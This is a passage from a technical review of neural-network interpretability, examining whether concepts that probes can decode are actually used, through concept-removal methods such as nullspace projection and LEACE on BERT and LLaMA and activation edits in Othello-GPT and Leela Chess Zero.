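Another difficulty is that the probe was a small nonlinear network with 200 hidden units, the kind that showed low selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's tests. A linear probe might have scored lower, and it might also have distinguished between the paired networks if the ordinary one represented tense in a simpler form.

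### A letter that is pure noise

The same paper includes a synthetic task that avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The premise and hypothesis are strings of the letters a and b, and the premise entails the hypothesis if both begin with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into some strings, always after the first letter, and later probed for whether a string contained it. They trained a BiLSTM on each of four versions:

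- In the noise version, c went into a random half of the strings. The probe detected it with 90.3% accuracy.
- In the second version, c went into premises that begin with a. This gives away the premise's first letter but not the answer. The probe scored 93.6%.
- In the third, c went into every string that begins with a, so the network could use c in place of the a. The probe scored 91.08%.
- In the last, c went into both strings whenever the answer was yes, so c alone gave the answer away. The probe scored 100%.

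Always giving the more common answer would have scored 50.2%, and all four networks solved their own task perfectly.

The noise version is better evidence of an inert property than any of the grammatical experiments. The letter varied throughout training, and the network answered correctly with or without it, so its choice of answer did not depend on c. However, c could still have slightly shifted the probabilities behind that choice. The probe was again nonlinear, but its accuracy stayed well above guessing at sizes from 10 to 1,000 units.

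Among BiLSTMs with 10 to 600 hidden units, the smaller ones solved the task as well as the larger ones, but the probe detected c less well in them.

Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove the information about c by attaching a classifier for c and training the network to make this classifier fail while still solving the task. In the noise version, the classifier's accuracy fell below 50% at every setting. But a new classifier, fitted afterwards, detected c with between 94.5% and 100% accuracy, higher than before the attempt, so the training had not removed the information.

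### Properties in the input and properties that take work

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained each network to name one of the three. Linear probes could already decode all three from the upper layers of untrained networks, and colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of one design. After training, the two features a network did not have to name were generally harder to decode than before, but probes still decoded them better than chance, so training had removed only part of the information that came through from the image.

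They also gave small networks an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the inputs could recover, and a hard one, which required combining inputs nonlinearly. Probes could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was unrelated to the label. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time throughout, but once the easy feature predicted the label reliably enough, the networks relied on the easy one instead, and probes could no longer reliably decode the hard one.

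If chess networks behave similarly, a decodable threat of mate is better evidence that the network uses the concept than a decodable piece count is, because a piece count is just a weighted sum of the input and detecting a threat takes more computation. This is a guess based on very small networks.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found something similar in small transformers that read strings of nested brackets of two types. Some learned to predict how many brackets were open at each point, which does not depend on bracket type. Others learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket. Jiang probed both groups for this type at points where the bracket had opened at least eight symbols earlier, using test strings matched so that neither symbol counts nor the last four symbols revealed the type. In the third of four layers, the type was barely decodable from the transformers trained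 to count, with a probe score of 0.543 where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.961 for those trained to predict the type.

This contrast did not reappear in two pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters, where the scores for bracket type were between 0.84 and 0.87. One of them, Pythia, scored 0.859 before any training on brackets, so the information may have come from pretraining, as it came from the GloVe vectors for tense.

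A property can also be useless because the training labels are too coarse to reflect it. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of a standard image dataset into five and trained a network on those. They could still recover the original ten classes by clustering the network's last-layer activations.

Jiang's version of this experiment gives weaker evidence of unused information than its reported chance level suggests. Jiang grouped four types of bracket into two classes and trained transformers only on the classes, predicting in advance that a probe for the four types would score no more than 0.30. The probe scored 0.591, which Jiang compares with a chance level of 0.251. But a probe that recovers only the class and guesses the type within it would already score about 0.5, so by this comparison the transformers kept a little of the useless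 distinction. The probe scored 0.506 on Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, which may have kept none of it.

### The nearest evidence from games

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the filtered-data experiment with a game-playing agent, though a limited search could have missed one. The closest result concerns Othello, in which players place discs on a board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the list of moves so far. At any point in a game, the contents of some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes could still decode these squares better than chance, but less well than the squares that mattered, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

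These squares are useless only for predicting the next move. The network also has to predict later moves, and a disc that is irrelevant now may soon affect which of them are legal. The experiment therefore shows that networks encode information before it is useful, but not that they encode information that is never useful.

In chess, a network is more likely to fail to use a useful concept than to encounter a useless one. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, studied this failure in agents trained by reward on a very simple game. The agent and a random process build a string of 0s and 1s, with chance deciding which of them adds each symbol, and the agent wins if the string ends in a given pattern, such as 101. To play well, the agent must track how much of the pattern the latest symbols complete. When the pattern was 1000, a linear probe decoded this state with an accuracy 0.62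 higher than always guessing the most common state would achieve. Yet the agents won only 41% as often as the best possible player.

One explanation is that the agents encoded the state but ignored it. Allchin tested this with the pattern 101 by changing the encoded state and checking whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to the one the new state called for. Across five training runs, this happened in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for equally large changes in a random direction. Two of the agents were no more sensitive to the state than to a random change, and the other three were clearly more sensitive. Networks trained by the same procedure can therefore differ in whether they use a decodable concept.

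### Why these experiments cannot give a frequency

*Probing Classifiers*, a survey from 2021, discusses Ravichander and colleagues' control datasets among its baselines and controls for probing. According to *Probing Classifiers* (2021), their results cast doubt on causal claims about encoded properties. For this purpose a single good example is enough, because it shows that a high probe score can occur without use. Estimating how often it occurs requires something else. Take a list of concepts and let u be the share that a network does not use. Let d₀ be the probability that a probe can decode an unused concept, and d₁ the probability that it can decode a used one. The share of decodable concepts that are unused is then

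u · d₀ / (u · d₀ + (1 − u) · d₁).

Experiments with useless properties help estimate d₀, the probability that an unused concept can be decoded, but not u, the share of all concepts that are unused, because the experimenters chose which properties to make useless. The share of decodable concepts that are unused depends heavily on u. If d₀ is 0.8 and d₁, the probability that a used concept can be decoded, is 1, the formula gives a share of 8% when u is 0.1 and 44% when u is 0.5.

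Even d₀ does not carry over easily from one setting to another. It seems to be high for a letter that appears in the input and low for a bracket type that a small transformer would have to compute. If an experimenter added a coloured marker to the chessboard that was irrelevant to the game, a network might well keep it decodable for many layers. That would be weak evidence about passed pawns, which take some computation to identify and often decide who wins.

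## Removing a property from a language model

Filtering the training data requires training the network, but a researcher can also remove a property from a finished network's activations and measure how much worse the network does its job. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tried this on BERT, an early language model from Google that learned by filling in missing words. If removing information about parts of speech makes BERT worse at predicting words, BERT was probably using it, and if the removal changes nothing, BERT probably wasn't, at least at that layer. Both conclusions require removing the property and nothing else, which is hard.

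### Iterative nullspace projection

Deleting a single direction from an activation seldom removes a property. As Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Null It Out*, several directions may each carry part of it, so a new probe can often recover the property from what is left. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats the deletion:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the activations onto the space where all of the probe's weighted sums are zero (its nullspace).
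3. Fit a new probe on the projected activations.
4. Continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues stopped within one point of that.

If Pᵢ is the projection from round i, the cleaned activation after k rounds is h′ = Pₖ … P₂P₁h. Each round can delete one direction per label, so removing a property with many labels uses up directions quickly. BERT's activation at each word has 768 dimensions. Removing information about the 41 dependency labels took 18 rounds and deleted 738 directions.

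Losing that many directions would damage almost any network, so the random-direction control that Elazar and colleagues used deletes equally many.

A second control deals with correlated properties. For example, a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so removing the role may also remove some information about position. In this give-back control, the researchers attached a 32-number code for the true label to each cleaned activation, then trained the codes and the word-prediction layer while the rest of BERT stayed frozen. If accuracy returns, losing the property is enough to explain the damage. They call this a test of selectivity, though they use the term differently from Hewitt and Liang. They argue that Hewitt and Liang's control task would not work here, because erasing what a probe learns from it would erase the identity of the words BERT has to predict.

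### Six properties at BERT's last layer

The study covered six properties of words. The first was the dependency label, which gives a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. The next two were part of speech with a fine set of 45 tags and with a coarse set of 12. The fourth was the named-entity label, which marks names of people, places and so on. The last two were whether a word starts a phrase and whether it ends one.

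In the first experiment, BERT received the complete sentence and had to reproduce each word from the last layer's activation at that word. Because the word was in the input, BERT was right 94.12% of the time on the data for the first three properties and 94.00% on the data for the others. All figures in the table except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | After random removal | After give-back |
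|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependency label | 11.44 | 76.00 | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| fine part of speech | 13.22 | 89.50 | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| coarse part of speech | 31.76 | 92.34 | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| named entity | 86.09 | 93.53 | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| phrase start | 59.25 | 85.12 | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| phrase end | 58.51 | 83.09 | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

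Probes decoded phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, about 25 points better than guessing. Removing them slightly raised word-prediction accuracy, from 94.00% to 94.21% for phrase starts and 94.32% for phrase ends, while random removal slightly lowered it. BERT's probabilities for the other words barely changed. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was 0.01 for both boundary properties and for their random controls. BERT therefore appears not to use phrase boundaries at this layer for this task.

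Removing part of speech lowered accuracy by 44 points more than random removal did for the fine tags, and by 28 points more for the coarse ones. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by almost 82, so only about 5 points are specific to the labels. The give-back control restored accuracy to just 73.78%, so the removal had also taken out much besides dependency labels. Even the 92.68% for the fine tags is not a full recovery, because adding the labels to intact activations and retraining raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original.

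### Does probe accuracy predict importance?

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy doesn't predict a property's importance. Across six properties, they report a rank correlation of 0.085 between the two (p = 0.871). But with so few properties, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relation in either direction.

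The finding of "no relation" also depends on the choice of measure. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would score 86.09%, so the probe adds only 7 points. If we rank the properties by the probe's lead over such guessing, the correlation with the fall in word accuracy is about 0.77. It is about 0.5 if we count only the damage beyond the random control. Neither correlation is statistically significant, but they make the finding look much less secure. The result for phrase boundaries doesn't depend on any of these rankings.

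*Probing via Prompting* makes a similar claim about GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using a blunter kind of removal. The researchers deleted whole attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. For each of five properties, they found the 96 heads out of 144 that mattered most for decoding it, and ran GPT-2 with only the other 48. GPT-2's prediction loss rose from 3.42 to between 7.04 and 7.64, compared with 6.94 when the 48 remaining heads were chosen at random. Removing the heads for each property therefore raised the loss more than removing random heads did, although the difference for semantic roles (who did what to whom) was only 0.1. The researchers stress that ranking the properties by importance gives a different order from ranking them by probe accuracy, but the two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.7. GPT-2 also barely worked in any condition with two-thirds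 of its heads gone, so small differences between properties are hard to interpret.

### Hiding the word

BERT learned to predict masked words, so reproducing a visible word is not quite what it was trained to do. Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with each target word masked, and two of the conclusions changed.

| Property | Directions removed | Words right before (%) | After removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
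|---|---|---|---|---|
| dependency label | 820 | 56.98 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| fine part of speech | 675 | 56.98 | 6.01 | 24.69 |
| coarse part of speech | 240 | 56.98 | 33.28 | 54.55 |
| named entity | 95 | 57.71 | 48.39 | 56.88 |
| phrase start | 35 | 57.71 | 56.89 | 57.46 |
| phrase end | 52 | 57.71 | 56.19 | 57.27 |

Phrase boundaries now matter a little. Removing phrase starts lowered the score by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for their random controls. This may be because BERT can largely copy a visible word but has to rely on sentence structure when the word is missing.

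Removing dependency labels, however, did no more damage than the random control. This test could not have detected whether BERT uses the labels, because the procedure deleted 820 directions from an activation with 768 numbers. Both the removal and the control therefore erased the whole activation.

The give-back control is also less informative here. Returning the coarse part of speech raised accuracy to 66.49%, above the original 56.98%, because the true tag of a hidden word is a strong clue to the word itself, and BERT did not originally have that clue.

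BERT's mistakes are better evidence that the procedure removed the intended property. After the researchers removed coarse part of speech, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate", "of" with "say" and "a" with "final". At 12,700 places where the right answer was a determiner, a conjunction or a punctuation mark, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.01% to 4.28%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.91% to 34.26%. This makes sense, since knowing the part of speech narrows a missing conjunction to a handful of candidates but a missing noun only to thousands.

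The researchers then removed one distinction at a time, such as the one between nouns and all other words. Removing the distinction for determiners lowered BERT's score by 5.94 points. Removing it for nouns lowered the score by only 1.19 points, not much more than the 0.92 that random removal could cause. The finding that BERT uses part of speech therefore applies mostly to a few small classes of words.

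### Removing a property one layer at a time

Phrase boundaries might have no effect at the last layer because BERT has already used them in earlier layers. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing properties from one earlier layer at a time and running the remaining layers as normal. With masked words, removal hurt performance most at layers 5 and 7 for phrase starts and at layer 6 for phrase ends. The loss for phrase starts was small in absolute terms, but the pattern supports the idea that BERT uses phrase boundaries mainly in its middle layers.

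A property often matters most at layers other than those where it is easiest to decode. With masked words, probes decoded coarse part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, yet removing it did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. With visible words, probes scored above 80% at every layer, but the damage peaked at layer 11, where removal did 40.99 points more damage than the random control. Also with visible words, removing any one of the properties improved word prediction at some layer.

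Later layers could also restore some of what the researchers removed. When they removed coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with words visible, probes on later layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 points below normal. Removing it from the upper layers lowered later scores by 16.57 to 46.39 points. With masked words, later layers restored little of what was removed from layer 2, and probes on them scored at most 42.1%, compared with 31.76% for guessing. If later layers can restore a property, removing it early will understate how much they rely on it.

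### A concept that correlates with something useful

Removal can also overstate use, and a small example shows how this can happen even when the random-direction control looks fine. Take an activation of 100 numbers,

h = (a, b, n₁, …, n₉₈),

where a and b are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, b equals a 90% of the time, and the other 98 entries are independent noise with the same variance. The output is the sign of a, so b has no influence on it.

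We now apply iterative nullspace projection to b. The first probe puts its weight on the second entry and predicts b perfectly, so the projection deletes that entry. The next probe puts its weight on a, which still matches b 90% of the time, so the projection deletes a too. A third probe finds no information about b, and the procedure stops. The output now has no information left to use, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

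Deleting two random directions out of 100 shrinks a by about 2% and adds a little noise, which almost never changes its sign. Accuracy under the random control therefore stays at about 100%, and b appears to be essential. But when the give-back control returns b, a new output layer can be right only 90% of the time, which suggests that the removal took something besides b. This shortfall would be easier to miss in a real experiment, where retraining can itself raise accuracy by several points.

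Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that even the first removal step can do harm, whereas in the example the harm came only from repeating it. Their proof covers probes that look for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, as the probes in the BERT study did. Suppose a network stores a person's gender and profession separately, and gender alone separates the two classes perfectly. If the people nearest the boundary happen to differ in profession too, tilting the boundary towards profession widens the gap. The probe then gives weight to profession even though gender is enough, and projecting out the probe's direction mixes the two features. In their illustration, a profession classifier that had ignored gender begins to depend on it.

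Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild conditions, each further projection shrinks the activation, so enough rounds can destroy all the information in it. *Shielded Representations* (2023) cites the same problem as a reason to remove concepts with nonlinear probes instead. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that iterative projection removed more of the useful features as the concept became more correlated with the task, until the classifier was guessing. When they started with a classifier that did not use the concept, the procedure made it either less accurate or dependent on the concept. They list amnesic probing among the affected methods, because researchers using it would interpret the resulting fall in accuracy as evidence that the model used the concept.

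This is a serious objection to the large losses for part of speech and dependency labels. It is a much weaker objection to the result for phrase boundaries, because removing too much should make a property look more important than it is.

### Removing as little as possible

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what it takes to defeat a linear probe. They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

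- No linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. (This covers the error measures normally used to train linear probes.)
- The average activation is the same for every label.
- Every entry of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

Equal averages are enough because, for a linear probe and a convex loss, replacing every activation with the average for its label never raises the average loss. If the averages are all equal, the probe then receives the same input every time and can do no better than a constant guess. It therefore could not have done better on the original activations either.

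Many edits satisfy these conditions, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For a yes/no concept z, let ẑ be the best linear estimate of z from the activation, shifted to have mean zero. The edit can then be written as

h′ = h − (ẑ / Var(ẑ)) · Cov(h, z).

LEACE removes only the part of each entry that ẑ predicts, and removing a single direction is enough. In the example, the best estimate of b is b itself, which has variance 1. Its covariance is 0.8 with the first entry, 1 with the second and 0 with the rest, so LEACE turns a into a − 0.8b and b into 0. The first entry is now ±0.2 when a and b agree and ±1.8 when they differ, but it always has the sign of a. The output therefore stays 100% correct, and b is correctly classified as unused.

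However, the sign of a − 0.8b still matches b 90% of the time. A trained probe doesn't use this because a − 0.8b is nine times as large in magnitude when its sign is wrong as when it is right, so the rare errors cancel the frequent successes (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8). *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that LEACE's guarantee concerns average loss, so a linear score may still rank examples better than chance. In this example, a − 0.8b would have an AUC of 0.81 for b. Any removal that preserved a would have to preserve something that predicts b, so this isn't a fault in LEACE for this purpose.

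Another method, SPLINCE, does more to protect the task. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as adding a requirement that the activation's covariance with the task label stay the same. This helps someone who wants to remove a sensitive attribute and keep a classifier working, but it is awkward for testing whether a network uses a property, because that test measures how much task performance falls when the property is removed, and SPLINCE protects that performance.

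Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to repeat amnesic probing for part of speech, with 18 coarse tags and visible words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while iterative projection removed 360. LEACE had only a mild effect on word prediction up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, the layer Elazar and colleagues had also identified. When Belrose and colleagues ran iterative projection themselves, its effect peaked at layer 6, which suggests that the older method's results can vary a lot.

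They also removed part of speech from every layer of several larger models, editing each layer before fitting the edit for the next. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, LEACE raised prediction error from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte, while random removal left it at 0.66. An earlier erasure method called SAL raised it to 3.26, so a researcher using only SAL would have greatly overestimated the importance of part of speech. LEACE may still overestimate it. In the largest Pythia model, error reached 3.20, higher than the 2.66 of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A network that had lost only part of speech should do at least as well as that baseline, so the later layers were probably receiving activations unlike those in training.

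### Amnesic probing with cleaner removal

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the original BERT experiment with iterative projection, LEACE and mean projection. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed mean projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. For each label, the method takes the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others, then deletes these directions in one step. It removes at most one direction per label, and in the correlated example it would also leave a's sign intact.

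The table shows word accuracy after removal, with the random control in brackets. The words were visible, and the original accuracy was 94.12%.

| Property | Iterative projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dependency label | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
| fine part of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| coarse part of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

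With iterative projection, removing random directions did more harm than removing dependency labels or fine part of speech, so the rerun gave no evidence that the model uses either property. For fine part of speech, this contradicts the original study, in which the random control left accuracy at 56.47%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in fitting the probes. Their run had to remove 765 directions rather than 585, and the extra deletions were enough to ruin accuracy in the control.

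All three properties passed with the more precise methods, but removing them did far less damage than it first appeared. Removing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original study, so most of the original loss came from removing other information along with the labels. Fine part of speech also became more important than dependency labels, reversing their original order. After give-back, accuracy was almost 97% for every property with either of the new methods.

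The result reversed even more clearly in the masked-word experiment. The original removal of dependency labels had done exactly as much damage as its control, but LEACE lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 48.20%, compared with 56.54% for random removal. Dependency labels therefore passed the test for use that they had previously failed, although BERT had not changed.

As usual with random deletions, these controls disturb the activations less than the removal does. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after each edit, where 1 means the activation's direction is unchanged. For dependency labels in masked sentences, it was 0.97 after random removal and 0.89 after LEACE. The larger disturbance could therefore cause some of the difference in accuracy, but probably not all of it, because the give-back control succeeded.

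Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not rerun the test for phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable. They expected little from it, since iterative projection had shown no clear effect and gentler methods were unlikely to show a larger one. That prediction is reasonable for the last layer. But without the rerun, the study's most interesting negative result, that BERT seemed not to use two of the six properties even though they were decodable, still rests on the original removal method.

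### How a used concept can survive removal

All these methods remove what a linear probe can find, but the layers of a network are nonlinear. Suppose an activation is (p, q, z), where p and q are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and z = pq. The next layer outputs p times q. A linear probe reads z from the third entry. LEACE deletes that entry but leaves p and q alone, because neither has any covariance with z. A new linear probe then does no better than chance. The output still equals z, but because the deletion didn't change it, the network appears not to use z. In fact, the network uses a nonlinear version of the concept, which the linear probe can't detect and LEACE doesn't remove.

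Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that they removed only linear information, and they occasionally found that a property was easier to decode in later layers after they removed it from an earlier one. Nonlinear information can also be removed, but it is hard to know when all of it is gone. Belrose and colleagues say that edits designed to defeat one family of nonlinear probes tend not to work against others. They conjecture that no practical method can defeat every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

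A concept the network uses can also seem unused because the rest of the network compensates for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different statement, then measured how much every other layer contributed to the score of the word the intact model preferred.

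Disabling a layer usually lowered the score of the model's preferred word by less than the layer had directly contributed, even though later layers may also depend on it. When the researchers disabled attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed more. Some late layers normally lower the preferred word's score, and they lowered it less when the score was already lower. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss. Disabling a layer there that contributes 10 points to a word's score might therefore lower the final score by only about 3. An experimenter who compared those 3 points with a control could easily conclude that the layer hardly mattered.

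This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would otherwise be an obvious explanation for the backups. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would make backups useful. They also suggest that important components may be the most likely to have backups.

Neither problem should much affect the finding that BERT's last layer doesn't need phrase boundaries when the word is visible. Elazar and colleagues treat everything after that layer as a single matrix that turns activations into word scores, so no later layer can use nonlinear information that the removal missed or repair the loss. Both problems are more likely to affect removal from earlier layers. McGrath and colleagues disabled whole layers rather than concepts, and they leave open whether later layers rebuild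 the missing features or only make up for the lost score. BERT recovers part of speech after it is removed from early layers, which suggests some rebuilding, but the recovery could also come from nonlinear information that the removal left behind.

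## Changing concepts inside game-playing networks

When researchers removed a property from BERT, they could measure only how much worse its predictions became. A board game allows a more precise test because the rules determine how the legal moves should change when a concept changes. If an edit makes a network encode a black disc as a white one, researchers can check whether its predictions match the legal moves on the edited board.

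### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this test on Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer they trained on the move lists of 20 million random but legal games. The network received only the names of the squares in the order of play, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training, compared with 93.29% before.

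Legal moves depend on where the discs are, so the network needs something like a representation of the board to predict them. Linear probes recovered the board poorly. When classifying each square as black, white or empty, they were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network.

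To edit a square, Li and colleagues adjusted the activation at the latest move in small steps, each of which made the nonlinear probe more likely to output the new state. They did this at every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also use the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. They then took the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted both the illegal moves in this list and the legal moves missing from it, so each mistake counts twice.

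Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. With the edit, they averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

These results have no matched control, such as an equally large edit unrelated to the board, but they hardly need one. Random damage to an activation could easily make the predictions worse, but it would not make them match the legal moves on one particular altered board.

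*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then showed that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white, whereas Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when the current player is Black and −1 when it is White. A disc is black when mt = +1. If the activation holds m and t separately, a linear probe cannot recover their product, because it computes only a weighted sum.

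A linear probe can still find the empty squares. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, so a probe that found them all and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. Nanda and colleagues' best linear probe for colours scored 75.0%. With the new labels, a linear probe scored 99.6%, while always choosing a square's most common state at that point in the game scored 61.8%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer Othello-GPT.

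With these labels, Nanda and colleagues edited the activation at every layer simply by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty".

| Edit | Study | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| change a square, reachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| change a square, unreachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| switch a disc's owner | Nanda and colleagues | 2.723 | 0.10 |
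| empty an occupied square | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| undo "just flipped" | Nanda and colleagues | 1.686 | 0.486 |

The last row concerns which discs the latest move had flipped. Linear probes could decode this too, and subtracting the "flipped" direction made the network's predictions closer to those for a board on which the disc had not flipped. This is weaker evidence that the network uses the concept than the other rows provide, because every disc that has just flipped belongs to the player who has just moved. "Flipped" therefore correlates with ownership, and subtracting its direction may also partly change how the network represents ownership.

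Nanda and colleagues also found a sign that the network doesn't always need the full board. From about the middle of the game, it often ranked all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first got all 64 squares right. Late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, a simpler rule may be enough to find them. But editing the encoded board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the later layers respond to it even when the unedited network might not need all of it to find the legal moves.

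How much a square matters also depends on the move. Li and colleagues changed the encoded state of one square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the large effects came almost entirely from the squares that made the move legal. Changing the other squares had little effect on that move, even though the probes can decode them too. In a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares also had large effects, which makes sense because experts choose between legal moves based on much of the board.

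### Future moves in Leela Chess Zero

Othello-GPT has to infer the board from a list of moves, as does the chess language model that Karvonen (2024) studied in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Leela Chess Zero receives the position directly, so the more interesting question is whether it encodes future moves.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a 15-layer transformer version of Leela. At each layer, the network has a separate activation of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. The researchers used the network without tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside it.

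They count each player's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. From 900,000 puzzles on the chess website Lichess, they kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook checkmates on h4.

Their probe predicts where the third move will land, using only Leela's activations on the starting position. It gives each square y the score

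(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c,

where h_y is the activation on square y, h_t is the activation on the square where the first move lands, and U, V and c are learned. Because the score multiplies two activations, this is a bilinear probe, not a linear one, and it can detect patterns that a weighted sum would miss. After layer 12 it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela, so the probe's flexibility cannot explain most of its success. The 92% applies only to puzzles that have one best line and that Leela solves. In an ordinary position with several reasonable continuations, there may be no single third move to decode.

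### Patching squares and cutting one connection

To test whether Leela uses this information, Jenner and colleagues paired each puzzle with a slightly altered position. The alteration changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so the difference probably matters for tactics and not for simple rules of thumb. They then copied the activation on one square, at one layer, from the altered position into Leela's run on the puzzle.

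They measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than this one, the first move's landing square and the altered square. Those largest effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

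Comparing the effect of patching one square with the largest effect among 61 others is a demanding test, but it doesn't control for how much each patch changes the activations. The activations on many of those 61 squares may barely differ between the two positions, so copying them would change little. Patching also replaces everything the network encodes on a square. In the example, the activation on h4 might encode which pieces attack that square now, as well as the rook's future arrival.

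A narrower intervention targets the future move more directly. Each attention head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which control how much information passes from each square to each other square. In the twelfth head of layer 12, the weight from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square is often large. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

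Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on the formula that produces this weight, so the probe and the intervention concern the same part of the computation and are more closely linked than in the AlphaZero study. But in most puzzles, cutting the connection lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, which suggests that the information also travels by other routes.

Leela also has heads that connect squares a knight, a bishop or a rook could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and stopped them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or the same heads at a random square, had little effect. So if the third move puts a rook on h4, the moves a rook could make from h4 seem to influence the choice of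 the first move.

### Longer lines and the opponent's replies

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and for the seventh move they were only somewhat better than on an untrained network. Accuracy also dropped sharply at the last layer, probably because the policy and value heads no longer need the future moves.

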